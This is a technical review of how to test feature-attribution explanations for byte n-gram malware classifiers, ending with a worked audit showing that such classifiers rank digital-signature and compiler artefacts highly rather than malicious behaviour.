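Hamm-grams do not, however, merge n-grams from overlapping windows. "irtual" and "rtualA" differ in all six positions, so no reasonable number of wildcards would merge them. A wildcard can also match unrelated code. If the missing byte in 55 ? D2 89 E5 is FF, the processor calls a function instead of clearing a register. Everett and colleagues tested accuracy but did not retrain models to see whether attributions became more stable. Having fewer near-copies should make them more stable, particularly because their Windows models used a lasso penalty, which does not determine how credit is divided among exact copies.

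### Scoring functions instead of instructions

A program's code is already grouped into functions, named or numbered blocks that each do one job. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) argues that analysts need explanations at the level of these functions. Its example is an Android app with 28,245 opcodes (the parts of instructions that specify the operation). The standard explanation highlights ten opcodes scattered through the code, and an analyst can learn almost nothing from them about what the app does.

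FINER uses existing tools to find where each function begins and ends, then scores whole functions. For SHAP and LIME, it treats each function as a single unit and hides it by replacing it with material from harmless software. For gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each input, it adds up the absolute scores inside the function. Summing favours long functions, since thousands of tiny scores can add up to a large one. FINER also combines several attribution methods, giving more weight to those whose highest-scoring functions lower the malware score most when hidden.

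SHAP ran out of memory when it treated every low-level feature as a player, but finished when it treated functions as players. How the scores are combined also matters. When He and colleagues chose functions by their number of top-scoring features instead of by the sum of their feature scores, hiding those functions lowered the malware score by 55% less for Android apps and 31% less for Windows programs.

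They also used hand-labelled functions from three pieces of malware, split into 13 files. For each file, they measured the probability that a malicious function outranks a harmless one. FINER averages 0.90 over the 13 files, compared with 0.78 for DeepReflect, an earlier tool for finding malicious functions, and 0.68 for a standard gradient method. There are few labels, though, and three of the files contain only one malicious function each.

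FINER's best function lists leave most of the prediction unexplained. Hiding the top 25 functions lowered the average malware score by 0.18 for Android apps and 0.21 for Windows programs. Those 25 are about 0.2% of the functions in an average Android app, and the rest may well contain enough similar evidence to keep the score high. FINER also retrains the classifier to make it easier to explain, which raised accuracy slightly. An analyst who wants to know why the original detector flagged a file therefore gets an explanation of a different model.

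### From k-mers to motifs

Biologists have had the same problem for longer. A k-mer is an n-gram of DNA letters. A protein that switches genes on or off typically recognises a motif, a short pattern that tolerates different letters at some positions, so one motif matches many k-mers. Ghandi, Lee and colleagues (2014) observe in *Enhanced Regulatory Sequence Prediction Using Gapped k-mer Features* that long k-mers are so rare that most are absent from any given sequence and their counts become unreliable. They left gaps in the k-mers to address this, much as hamm-grams do with bytes.

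Gapped k-mers are still too numerous for people to read, so later methods score individual letters instead and rebuild the motifs from those scores. *GkmExplain* (Shrikumar, Prakash and Kundaje, 2019) scores each letter of a sequence for a classifier built on gapped k-mers. TF-MoDISco then finds the recurring patterns. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe its main steps in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*.

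1. **Add up the letter scores** in a window that slides along the sequence one letter at a time.
2. **Set a threshold** by comparing the totals with those expected from noise.
3. **Cut out the highest-scoring window** with some letters on either side, discard any window that overlaps it by more than half, and repeat.
4. **Compare the segments** from all the sequences, allowing for the fact that DNA can be read from either strand.
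5. **Cluster similar segments** and combine each cluster into a motif.

Step 3 handles overlapping windows directly, because a stretch of DNA yields one segment however many k-mers it contains. The comparison also uses the scores that other letters would have received in the same place. These scores show which substitutions would also score well, even if they never occur in the segment.

Shrikumar and colleagues report that GkmExplain accurately identified the predictive patterns in simulated DNA with planted motifs, and ran far faster than SHAP. This simulation tests the letter scores more than the clustering. On real data about where proteins bind, GkmExplain and TF-MoDISco together recovered motifs without redundant copies.

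Biologists can check such groups against catalogues of known motifs. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) measures how closely each known motif is matched, how many times the same motif is found, and how many extra motifs match nothing relevant. On experimental data, it builds the list of relevant motifs by pooling the competing methods' best matches and keeping those with support in the literature. No method is therefore penalized for a motif that all of them missed, which is a mild case of choosing the groups after seeing the result.

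Merging k-mers can also create patterns that are not in the data. Biologists usually store a motif as a table of letter frequencies at each position. *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* points out that this assumes the positions are independent. If the real sequences contain only AC and GT at two neighbouring positions, AT and GC will match the table just as well. Listing the k-mers separately avoids this but produces a longer list.

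An analyst could apply the same idea to malware by spreading each n-gram's attribution over the bytes where it occurs and adding up the credit at each byte. "irtual", "rtualA" and "ualAll" would then combine into one peak over VirtualAlloc. The method would need some changes, because TF-MoDISco's first, rough comparison of segments is specific to DNA, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, and the credit for a byte n-gram that occurs five times in a file has no single location. Malware analysts would also have to decode the resulting patterns themselves, or at least compare them with sequences they have already identified.

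## Testing whether the explanation reflects what the model learned

An explanation method could divide the gap between a file's score and the average score equally among all the features. The attributions would add up correctly, and the features would tie after every retraining, so the method would pass any stability test. But the attributions would contain no information about what the model learned. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out that an explanation can be stable and even faithful but still trivial. They judge an explanation by how much it narrows down the models that could have given the prediction. If the models that would also have given this explanation are as varied as the full set, the explanation is uninformative.

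All four tests below would catch the equal split. Real methods fail less obviously, and a method can pass one test and fail another.

### Comparing with a model that has learned nothing

If a ranking reflects what a model learned from its training files, a model that learned nothing from them should give a different ranking.

1. **Train a control** on the same files with the family labels shuffled, so that no sequence has a real connection with any family. For a neural network, a copy with random weights also works. Keep the same list of n-grams, because two models with different features could hardly agree whatever the explainer did.
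2. **Explain the same test files** with the original model and the control, and compute the top-k overlap.
3. **Compare that figure** with the overlap between two models trained on the real labels with different seeds.

The explanation passes if the rankings from the two properly trained models overlap much more with each other than with the control's ranking. If the overlaps are about the same, most of the ranking comes from something other than the labels.

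Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced both controls for image classifiers, where an explanation is usually a map of the pixels that mattered. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). With most methods, a network trained on random labels and one trained on the correct labels gave nearly the same map for a handwritten 0. Some maps that looked alike differed on some numerical measures, so the result can depend on the choice of measure.

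Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran a similar test on text. They built classifiers on four pretrained language models, trained each on four collections of documents, and compared the top 25% of words in each document. These are the average Jaccard overlaps, in per cent:

| Explanation method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
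|---|---|---|
| Gradient (response to a small change in each input) | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients (gradients summed on the way from a blank input) | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two random lists of this size would overlap by about 14%. On average, SHAP clearly passes and the plain gradient fails. But SHAP did not pass in every one of the 16 combinations of model and collection. With the language model RoBERTa on one set of film reviews, SHAP's lists overlapped by 50% between trained models and by 85% with the untrained one.

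The control model in this study was still partly trained, because Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers they had added to the pretrained language model. Some of the overlap may therefore come from what the pretrained model had already learned about which words matter in a sentence. A byte n-gram classifier has no pretrained part, so randomising it would give a cleaner control.

They also count it as a failure that, for the untrained model, the attributions picked out influential words better than a random ranking did. That seems wrong, because an untrained model still responds more to some words than to others, and a good explainer should find them. But the result does show that a high score on a removal test is not evidence that the model has learned anything, so their advice to measure an untrained model as a baseline is sound.

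N-gram rankings can overlap with a control's for a mundane reason. In a linear model with independent features, a sequence with weight w that occurs in a fraction q of files has an average absolute SHAP value of

$$2\,|w|\,q(1-q)$$

If two sequences have equal weights, one found in half the files gets 25 times as much attribution as one found in 1% of them. Common sequences therefore tend to rank high even when the weights are random. Some overlap beyond chance is normal, so step 3 compares it with the overlap between trained models.

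Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on the model, but not that it is correct. The result can also change with the task. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation among the methods that Adebayo and colleagues found to be independent of the model's parameters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passes when the test uses different images and labels.

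Passing the random-weights test also doesn't mean that an explanation helps people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked people to judge whether an image classifier's label was right. Participants were correct 72.44% of the time with only the classifier's confidence score and 72.58% with maps from GradCAM, which had passed the test. With maps of the most prominent object, which a separate program drew without using the classifier, they were correct 72.06% of the time. A third of these images had been altered to fool the classifier. On ordinary photographs, the maps raised accuracy by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, including those drawn without the classifier.

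### Removing the top features

If a model depends on the top-ranked features, removing them should hurt its performance more than removing others. Briguglio and Saad tried this on two of their models to test how robust the models were.

In the regression, setting the nine sequences with the largest weights for Kelihos_ver3 to 0 in every file changed 22,863 entries in the feature table and caused 24 more errors, 17 of them among the family's 2,942 files. The nine weights sum to 25.1, so this change would divide the predicted odds of belonging to the family by about 80 billion for a file that contained all nine sequences. It is surprising that so few predictions changed.

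The model may withstand the loss of nine chosen features and still be vulnerable to one small change in how the malware's author builds the program. Briguglio and Saad estimate that about eleven of the 20 most heavily weighted sequences are enough for a 90% probability, so removing nine leaves just enough. Six of the remaining eleven are the equally weighted pieces of function names. If a new version of the malware had different hints, all six could go to 0 together. The other five would then give a probability of about 26% at most, not counting the many sequences with smaller weights.

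The test on the neural network is weaker. Briguglio and Saad set the four most relevant sequences to 0 in every Kelihos_ver3 file that the network had classified correctly, and it made no further errors. Two of the four, 930644697370 and 064469737061, come from the eight bytes 00 93 06 "Dispa". A third six-byte sequence from those bytes, 009306446973, ranked seventh in the network's list and was not set to 0, so the files still contained evidence of the same function name. Briguglio and Saad conclude that the network is "somewhat robust" for this family, but the result would be the same if the network relied heavily on that name and could recognise it from any one of the three sequences.

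Setting single features to 0 can also create rows that no real file would produce. The eight bytes 00 06 07 "GetDC" contain three 6-grams:

| 6-gram | Bytes it covers | Value after removing only the middle one |
|---|---|---|
| 000607476574 | 1 to 6 | 1 |
| 060747657444 | 2 to 7 | 0 |
| 074765744443 | 3 to 8 | 1 |

A file that contains the first and third sequences in this position contains all eight bytes, so it must also contain the second. Removing the second would mean changing one of bytes 2 to 7, each of which also belongs to the first or third. The row 1, 0, 1 could only come from a file in which the outer two sequences occur in separate places. A model that never met such a row in training may give almost any output for it, so the damage is little evidence about real files.

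A better procedure edits the file.

1. **Choose a group** by a rule fixed beforehand, such as every n-gram that overlaps with a given function name.
2. **Overwrite the bytes** behind it wherever they occur, and compute the whole row again. This turns off all the overlapping n-grams and turns on any that the new bytes create. The program may no longer run, but the classifier reads only the bytes.
3. **Do the same to random groups** that have as many members and occur in about as many files.
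4. **Compare the drops** in the score as well as the number of errors, because a score can fall a long way before the predicted family changes.

The ranking passes if removing its top groups lowers the model's performance clearly more than removing random ones, as it did for the top five features in Balfaqih and Arief's freight data. If removing a group has no effect, either the model does not use that group or it has a substitute elsewhere in the file. Removing several groups at once can help distinguish these explanations.

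Retraining the model after removing a group of features shows whether the other features can replace that group, not whether the original model relied on it. Suppose that overwriting a group lowers accuracy from 96% to 70%, and retraining without it brings accuracy back to 95%. The original model relied on the group, but the data contained an adequate replacement. Someone who looked only at the retrained model would wrongly conclude that the group had never mattered. If retraining recovers only 75%, the group held information that the other features lack. Briguglio and Saad suggest further training on files without the heavily weighted sequences, to make the model use more varied evidence, but they did not try it.

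Removing some features from the bottom of the ranking is also useful, because a model can depend on a feature with a low SHAP value. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is exactly 0 for every real input. SHAP combines values from different inputs, and the model's output for those artificial combinations can cancel the feature's effect. The paper therefore recommends shuffling each column separately before computing the SHAP values. It proves that if a feature then scores 0 on every combination that shuffling could produce, the model does not depend on it. With n-grams, most of the shuffled rows would be impossible files, so the check may keep a sequence that only matters in such files, which is fairly harmless when the aim is to discard features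 safely.

### Planting a known signal

With a real malware family, nobody knows in advance what the correct ranking is. Testers can avoid this problem by adding a signal to the training data and checking whether the explanation finds it, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with DNA motifs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses images that contain more than one object, where only one object determines the label. That object is a shape in one version and a handwritten digit in another. The maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network.

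For a byte classifier, the test could go like this.

1. **Invent a string** of 16 bytes that occurs nowhere in the collection. It contains eleven 6-grams.
2. **Insert it** into most of one family's files and a few of the others, somewhere that does not disturb the existing code, such as the end of the file.
3. **Run the whole procedure again**, including the choice of n-grams, and train a new model.
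4. **Check that the model uses the string** by adding it to test files from other families. If their scores for the chosen family do not rise, the explainer has nothing to find.
5. **Look for the string in the ranking**, both as eleven separate features and as one group.

If the model uses the string but neither ranking puts it near the top, the explanation has failed. If only the group ranks high, the explainer works but splits the credit among the copies. Real sequences that matter just as much could then be missing from the top of the ungrouped list for the same reason.

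A planted rule needs a definite expected answer, and that is harder than it sounds when features are correlated. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, work out exact attributions for a model whose output is x + xy, where x and y are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their formulas for conditional SHAP give these values for the input x = 1, y = 0, where the output is 1:

| Correlation of x and y | Average output | Credit to x | Credit to y |
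|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The model is the same in both rows, but with a correlation of 0.8, learning that y is 0 lowers the expected output from 0.8 to 0, so y gets negative credit. A tester who expected y to get no credit would report a failure, although the calculation is correct. The answer used to check the method has to fit the method's definition of importance.

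Even a full pass shows only that the explanations can recover signals like the planted one. A single string that appears in almost every file of a family is about the easiest signal to find. It would be sensible to also plant a weaker signal and another that depends on two strings together.

### Predicting how the model will respond

A user who acts on an explanation is usually predicting roughly how much the score would change if part of the file were different, and that prediction can be tested directly.

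1. **Choose some edits**, such as overwriting one function name in each of fifty files.
2. **Write down the change** in score that the attributions imply for each.
3. **Make the edits**, compute the features again and run the model.
4. **Compare the errors** with those of a simple guess, such as the average change over all the edits.

The explanation passes if it beats the simple guess. Step 2 needs care because a SHAP value is not the effect of removing a feature. In the earlier linear example, a sequence had a SHAP value of +1.4, but removing it would lower the score by its full weight of 2.

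For more complex models the gap can be much wider. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for any method with two properties, both of which SHAP has. A method is *complete* if its attributions sum to the difference between the output and the average output. It is *linear* if, when a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function. The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the output changes as one feature moves a little, for instance whether it rises or falls. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any rule this person might use,

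$$\text{sensitivity} \leq 1 - \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Random guessing does equally well on these measures.

When a model has only one feature, that feature's attribution is the output for the input in question minus the average output over the background data. Suppose the output is 0 at this input and rises as the feature increases. Half the background data lie nearby and have an average output of 0. The other half lie far away and have an output of −2. The overall average is −1, so the attribution is +1. Reversing the slope nearby keeps the nearby average at 0, so the attribution is still +1, even though increasing the feature now lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model exists for every combination of attribution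 and nearby behaviour.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often ordinary models behave this way. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. The researchers advise choosing a precise question and querying the model to answer it. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a small but definite sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

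The theorem as stated does not apply to byte n-grams, because it needs features that vary over a range, and these are only ever 0 or 1. But the same mistakes are possible. Suppose a detector gives these scores, and that SHAP treats an unknown sequence as absent:

| Sequences in the file | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.20 |
| B only | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.90 |

For a file with both, A lowers the score by 0.30 if it is added first and raises it by 0.30 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0. Yet removing A from the file would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.60. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP score. A feature is irrelevant if it is in no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends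 such examples to models that predict a number, and mentions a proposal that subject experts check SHAP's results.

Enouen and Liu reply that Bilodeau and colleagues use a SHAP value from one input to answer a question about other inputs. If the features do not interact, such questions are easy to answer by recomputing the SHAP value as the feature changes and plotting the results. They see interactions as the real limitation. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, and comparing its accuracy with the original model's. On forest cover data, the additive model reached 72.4% accuracy and a neural network 80.4%, so they would distrust SHAP there.

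Briguglio and Saad in effect ran this check. When features are only 0 or 1, a logistic regression is an additive model until its last step, which turns the sum into a probability. Their regression's balanced accuracy was within a percentage point of the forest's and higher than the network's. This is encouraging but not enough, because the forest might reach a similar accuracy by using interactions. It would be better to train the regression to predict the forest's own scores. An additive model can also be accurate even when its n-grams overlap, and Enouen and Liu count such redundancy in their theorems as a kind of interaction that SHAP obscures.

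*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a newsletter article by mindfulmodeler, defends these methods more generally. It objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that people should not rely on them until someone has defined perfectly what they measure. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Bilodeau and colleagues, who complain that people use attributions for questions they could answer by querying the model directly. For a 0/1 feature in one file, that takes a single query.

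Günther and colleagues reach a related result for decision trees. SHAP explanations are uninformative, in their sense, if the tree could have any depth, and become informative if it is known to be shallow. Briguglio and Saad let the trees in their forest keep splitting until a leaf held only one or two files, so the trees could grow deep. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers publish facts about the model's simplicity along with the explanation, or show that the explanation holds for a whole region of inputs. Correct predictions for many edits to many files would be evidence that it holds for a region.

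Even a ranking that predicts the model's responses well can consist of artefacts. Detecting those requires changing the make-up of the training data.

### Which test to run first

1. **The shuffled-label control.** It takes one extra training run, or a few to allow for chance. If the control's ranking looks like the original, there is little point in testing that ranking further. The control also provides the baseline for the removal test.
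2. **The planted signal.** It is the only test with a known answer, and it checks the choice of n-grams, the explainer and the grouping together. If they miss an obvious string, a poor result on the real ranking would be hard to interpret.
3. **Removal without retraining**, by groups. This shows whether the top of the ranking matters to the model at all.
4. **Prediction of particular changes.** It can use the same groups and editing software as the removal test, and should concentrate on the claims that someone intends to act on.
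5. **Removal with retraining.** It needs a new model for every group, and it mainly reveals whether the data contain a substitute.

An analyst who has the finished detector but not its training files can run only the third and fourth tests. If time is short, the fourth is the better choice because it checks the statement that will go into the report.

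## A worked audit of a malware classifier

*Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) examines whether malware classifiers recognise malicious behaviour or only something that tends to accompany it. Mohammed and Zhang trained a classifier to separate malware from harmless programs, retrained it many times, and worked with security experts to read the bytes behind its top features. They mainly suspected that such classifiers were detecting packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that unpacks it when it runs. Malware authors pack programs to hide them from scanners, but ordinary software companies also do it to protect their code, so a classifier that treats packing as a sign of malice will raise many false alarms.

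### The design

The data came from *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, a 2020 study by Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues. The dataset contains 50,724 Windows programs: 4,396 unpacked harmless ones, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. Mohammed and Zhang used 56,526 features per program. About 13,000 are byte 6-grams, and the rest include text strings, sequences of instructions, imported functions and measurements such as entropy (how random the bytes look).

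The researchers built six mixes of about 8,792 files. Half of each mix was packed malware and the other half was harmless files. Across the six mixes, the packed share of the harmless files rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. For each mix, the researchers drew five samples with as little overlap as possible and trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on each sample. Every model was more than 90% accurate.

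The audit's ranking came from TRUSTEE, a program that fits a surrogate decision tree. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

1. **Draw a random sample** of the training files and train a tree to reproduce the model's predictions.
2. **Find the files where the tree and the model disagree**, and add them to the pool with the model's answers, so that later trees see them more often.
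3. **Repeat** a set number of times, keep the tree that imitates the model best, and prune it to its busiest branches.
4. **Do all of this several times** and choose the tree whose decisions agree most with those of the others.

Step 4 is meant to make the explanation stable, but it compares the trees' decisions, not their features. If two n-grams occur in the same files, a tree that uses one and a tree that uses the other will agree perfectly.

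Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with 30% samples and 50 trees per round. Mohammed and Zhang used 10% samples and 20 trees, so each tree started from about 880 files with 64 features each. With so few files, many features will separate the classes almost equally well. If the top feature changes in the next run, the cause could therefore be the new files, the new training seed or the tree. Running TRUSTEE five times on a single model would have shown how much of the change comes from the tree.

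### One mix, five runs

These are the top features for the mix in which 40% of the harmless files were packed. Importance is each feature's share of the surrogate tree's total, and the last three columns count the files that contain the sequence.

| Run | Top feature | Importance | Unpacked harmless (of 2,637) | Packed harmless (of 1,758) | Packed malware (of 4,396) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010505070308 | 0.555 | 1,615 | 1,174 | 180 |
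| 2 | 0D0109063182 | 0.540 | 1,543 | 1,171 | 162 |
| 3 | 010505070308 | 0.464 | 1,615 | 1,201 | 170 |
| 4 | 050507030830 | 0.459 | 1,607 | 1,192 | 167 |
| 5 | 060355040B13 | 0.482 | 1,616 | 1,228 | 220 |

(The paper prints only five bytes for runs 2 and 4. The missing byte here comes from its XGBoost results, which list what appear to be the same features.)

Five runs gave four different top n-grams, and only one of the ten pairs of runs, 1 and 3, agreed. Someone who could not read the sequences would reasonably conclude that the ranking is unstable, although the four sequences occur at suspiciously similar rates. Each is in about 60% of the unpacked harmless files, two thirds of the packed harmless files and 4% or 5% of the malware.

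Mohammed and Zhang looked up these sequences and found them in the block of data that holds a program's digital signature, usually at the end of the file. The block includes certificates, which identify the signer. Certificates are written as a series of items, each with a type, a length and a value, as Let's Encrypt's *A Warm Welcome to ASN.1 and DER* explains. Many of the values are object identifiers, which are standard reference numbers such as 2.5.4.6 for "country name". With those rules, two of the n-grams can be read byte by byte:

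| Byte | In 010505070308 | Byte | In 060355040B13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Internet | 06 | An object identifier follows |
| 05 | Security | 03 | It is three bytes long |
| 05 | Mechanisms | 55 | 2.5, directory services |
| 07 | Certificate standards | 04 | 4, attributes of a person or organisation |
| 03 | Purposes of a certificate | 0B | 11, organisational unit |
| 08 | Time stamping | 13 | A piece of plain text follows |

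The first n-gram is the end of the identifier 1.3.6.1.5.5.7.3.8, which Housley's *Object Identifier Registry for the PKIX Working Group* (2014) lists as "time stamping". A certificate with this identifier belongs to a service that confirms when someone signed a file. The second n-gram introduces the name of a department, such as the part of a company that issues certificates. The byte 55 stands for 2.5 because the format merges an identifier's first two numbers into one, as 40 × 2 + 5 = 85, which is 55 in hexadecimal.

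The n-grams from runs 2 and 4 are just as easy to identify. The one from run 4 is the run 1 n-gram shifted by one byte. In the run 2 n-gram, 0D ends the number assigned to the company RSA Security, 01 09 06 means "countersignature", and 31 82 begins the countersignature's data. *Selected Object Classes and Attribute Types* (Nystrom and Kaliski, 2000) lists countersignatures among the attributes used in signed messages. Windows programs commonly use one to hold the time stamp.

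How many runs agree depends on how broadly one groups the n-grams:

| Grouping rule | Runs that agree | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same n-gram | 1 and 3 | 1 of 10 |
| Overlapping n-grams | 1, 3 and 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Anything to do with time stamps | 1 to 4 | 6 of 10 |
| Any digital-signature data | All five | 10 of 10 |

The experts chose their categories after seeing the features, but the agreement is too strong to be chance. Even if a tenth of all 56,526 features were signature data, five random picks would all be signature data about once in 100,000 tries. The broad group also corresponds to one physical block that a program either has or lacks.

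The rest of the ranking is less stable. The second-ranked feature was a text fragment in three runs and an instruction sequence in the other two, so only 4 of the 10 pairs of runs match even at the level of these broad groups.

### A harder case

When 80% of the harmless files were packed, all five runs had different top features. No pair agreed.

| Run | Top feature | Probable meaning | Harmless files (of 4,396) | Malware (of 4,396) |
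|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "://www" | Part of a web address | 3,177 | 403 |
| 2 | 86F70D010905 | Signing time | 2,973 | 244 |
| 3 | 060355040B13 | Organisational unit | 2,997 | 233 |
| 4 | 0D0101050500 | Type of signature | 2,947 | 219 |
| 5 | 0B06092A8648 | Start of an identifier from RSA Security | 2,889 | 155 |

Four of these are clearly signature data, which gives agreement in 6 of 10 pairs. If "://www" belongs with them, all 10 pairs agree. Web addresses appear in certificates, for example to link to a list of cancelled certificates, but also in help menus, update routines and malware that downloads more malware. "://www" occurs in 403 malicious files, and none of the other sequences occurs in more than 244. The runs used different samples, but a gap that large suggests that some of the addresses are outside signatures.

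This feature is the only one of the five that most people could read at a glance, and it is also the hardest to classify. An analyst could classify it by counting how many of the matches fall inside the signature block. Until then, the result is 6 to 10 pairs out of 10, depending on how this feature is classified.

### Changing the mix

Changing the make-up of the training data can expose an artefact that retraining on the same kind of data cannot. If packing is what separates the classes, the features that depend on it should lose their predictive value once harmless packed files are added to the training set.

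This is what happened to the top feature in the first mix, where every harmless file was unpacked and every malicious one was packed. In four of five runs it was the string "QQSV". It looks like text, but the bytes 51 51 53 56 are four x86 instructions that put values on the stack, and Mohammed and Zhang traced them to code produced by Microsoft's compiler. The string occurs in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files and in fewer than 400 malicious ones, most likely because packing scrambles the code in which it would appear. (Their text gives at least 3,350 occurrences in harmless files. Adding the malicious files to 3,018 gives between 3,357 and 3,391, so the text probably counts both classes.)

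Here is how the top features changed as packed files replaced unpacked ones:

| Harmless files that are packed | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | "QQSV" in four runs, an instruction sequence in one | Identical to TabNet |
| 20% | Mainly signature data | "QQSV" in one run, signature data in two, "oratio" and " Code " in the others |
| 40% | Signature data in all five | Signature data in all five |
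| 60% | Mainly signature data | Signature data in all five |
| 80% | Signature data in four, "://www" in one | Signature data in all five |
| 100% | Mainly signature data and text | Signature data in all five |

The most misleading ranking was also the most stable by the simplest measure. "QQSV" came first in four runs, so 6 of 10 pairs of runs agreed on the top feature, compared with 1 of 10 and 0 of 10 in the two mixes above. Sampling may explain some of that agreement, because the collection has only 4,396 unpacked harmless files and every run of the first mix had to use all of them.

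The switch to signatures was probably a small change for the models. A rule that calls a file harmless if it contains "QQSV", and malicious otherwise, would be right for 80% of the files in the first mix. The same rule using the time-stamping n-gram would be right for about 79%, assuming the n-gram is as common among all the unpacked harmless files as in the later sample. Signatures were therefore nearly as useful from the start, and they remain useful when packed files are added because developers sign programs after packing them.

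XGBoost gives the better evidence that the pattern does not depend on the type of model. In the last four mixes, its top feature was signature data in all 20 runs, even though the exact n-gram matched in only 5 of 40 pairs of runs. In three of those runs the n-gram was 061302555331, a certificate's country field set to "US". The first mix adds no evidence, because the paper lists the same five features for XGBoost as for TabNet, with the same importance scores to three decimal places. Two such different models are unlikely to produce identical results, so this looks like a copying error.

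Aghakhani and colleagues had already varied the mix of packed and unpacked files in 2020, but they concentrated on errors. When they trained a random forest with no packed harmless files, it wrongly flagged 23.4% of the packed harmless files and 2.6% of the unpacked ones. As packed files replaced unpacked ones in the training data, false alarms fell for packed files but rose from 3.2% to 16.2% for unpacked files. Between 44 and 49 of the forest's 50 most important features were byte n-grams, which the researchers mostly reported as a group without explaining what they represented.

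Aghakhani and colleagues did decode some n-grams in another experiment. They repacked the programs themselves with nine common packers, trained the forest on eight packers at a time and tested it on the ninth. The most important features now came from the headers of .CAB files, a type of compressed archive. In the original collection, these features occur in 6,717 harmless files and 1,269 malicious ones. The packers left these features in place, so the forest could still use them to separate harmless files from malicious ones without learning what the programs do.

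### How much reflects behaviour

Mohammed and Zhang conclude that less than 10% to 15% of the features that TRUSTEE marked as important reflect malicious behaviour. The share is higher in their tables of the top three features for three of the mixes. Instruction sequences, which they count as behaviour because they come from executable code, make up 13 of the 45 entries (29%) but only about 15% of the importance. The share may be lower among the features and mixes that the tables leave out.

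Even 15% is too high, because some of these sequences are not signs of malice. One is two comparisons, each followed by a conditional jump, which is common in programs of every kind. Another, the top feature in the remaining run of the first mix, is "inc, add, inc, add". It occurs in 3,408 harmless files and 628 malicious ones, so it can hardly be a sign of malice. It may be text rather than code, because "BABA", stored with two bytes per letter as Windows often does, disassembles into exactly these four instructions.

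### Readable names that also changed

The last experiment used EMBER, a public dataset of features extracted from Windows programs. Mohammed and Zhang trained XGBoost on it and applied TRUSTEE as before. They list three runs:

| Run | Feature | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | byteentropy_77 | 1.000 |
| 2 | imports_USER32.dll_18=GetDC | 1.000 |
| 3 | strings_urls | 0.775 |
| 3 | histogram_131 | 0.225 |

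Some of these names are fairly readable. "strings_urls" evidently concerns web addresses in the file, and GetDC is the drawing function that also appeared in Briguglio and Saad's features. Readable names made the disagreement easier to see but did not prevent it. No feature appears twice, and the randomness of some bytes, a drawing function and web addresses do not belong together in any sensible group.

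They take the result to mean that the classifier depends almost entirely on one feature at a time, but the surrogate is a more likely cause. An importance of 1 means that the tree used a single feature. In run 2, judging by its name, that feature was only whether GetDC is at position 18 in the list of functions that the program imports from USER32.dll. A tree that uses only this feature can split the files just once, into two groups, which probably doesn't reproduce the decisions of a classifier that is more than 95% accurate. The paper doesn't report how often any of its trees agreed with the model, and without that figure these three runs are weak evidence about XGBoost.

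EMBER is also a less independent check than it seems. Aghakhani and colleagues took about two thirds of their initial files from it.

### Stable, probably used, and still an artefact

A simpler model that matched the classifier's decisions would not prove which features the classifier relies on, either. Jacobs and colleagues fitted a decision tree to a network that detects traffic from VPNs (encrypted connections that hide where data is going). The tree used three bytes of each input and matched the network's decisions perfectly. But when they altered those three bytes, the network performed exactly as well as before, because it could use many other bytes in their place. They had to scramble the first 128 bytes to lower the network's F1-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.96 to 0.40.

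Signature n-grams are interchangeable in the same way, so the importance of any one of them means little. But as a group they ranked first in nearly every run across five mixes and two types of model, so TabNet and XGBoost very probably use them. Overwriting the whole signature block in some test files and rerunning the models would confirm this. The edit is easy because most programs run without a signature.

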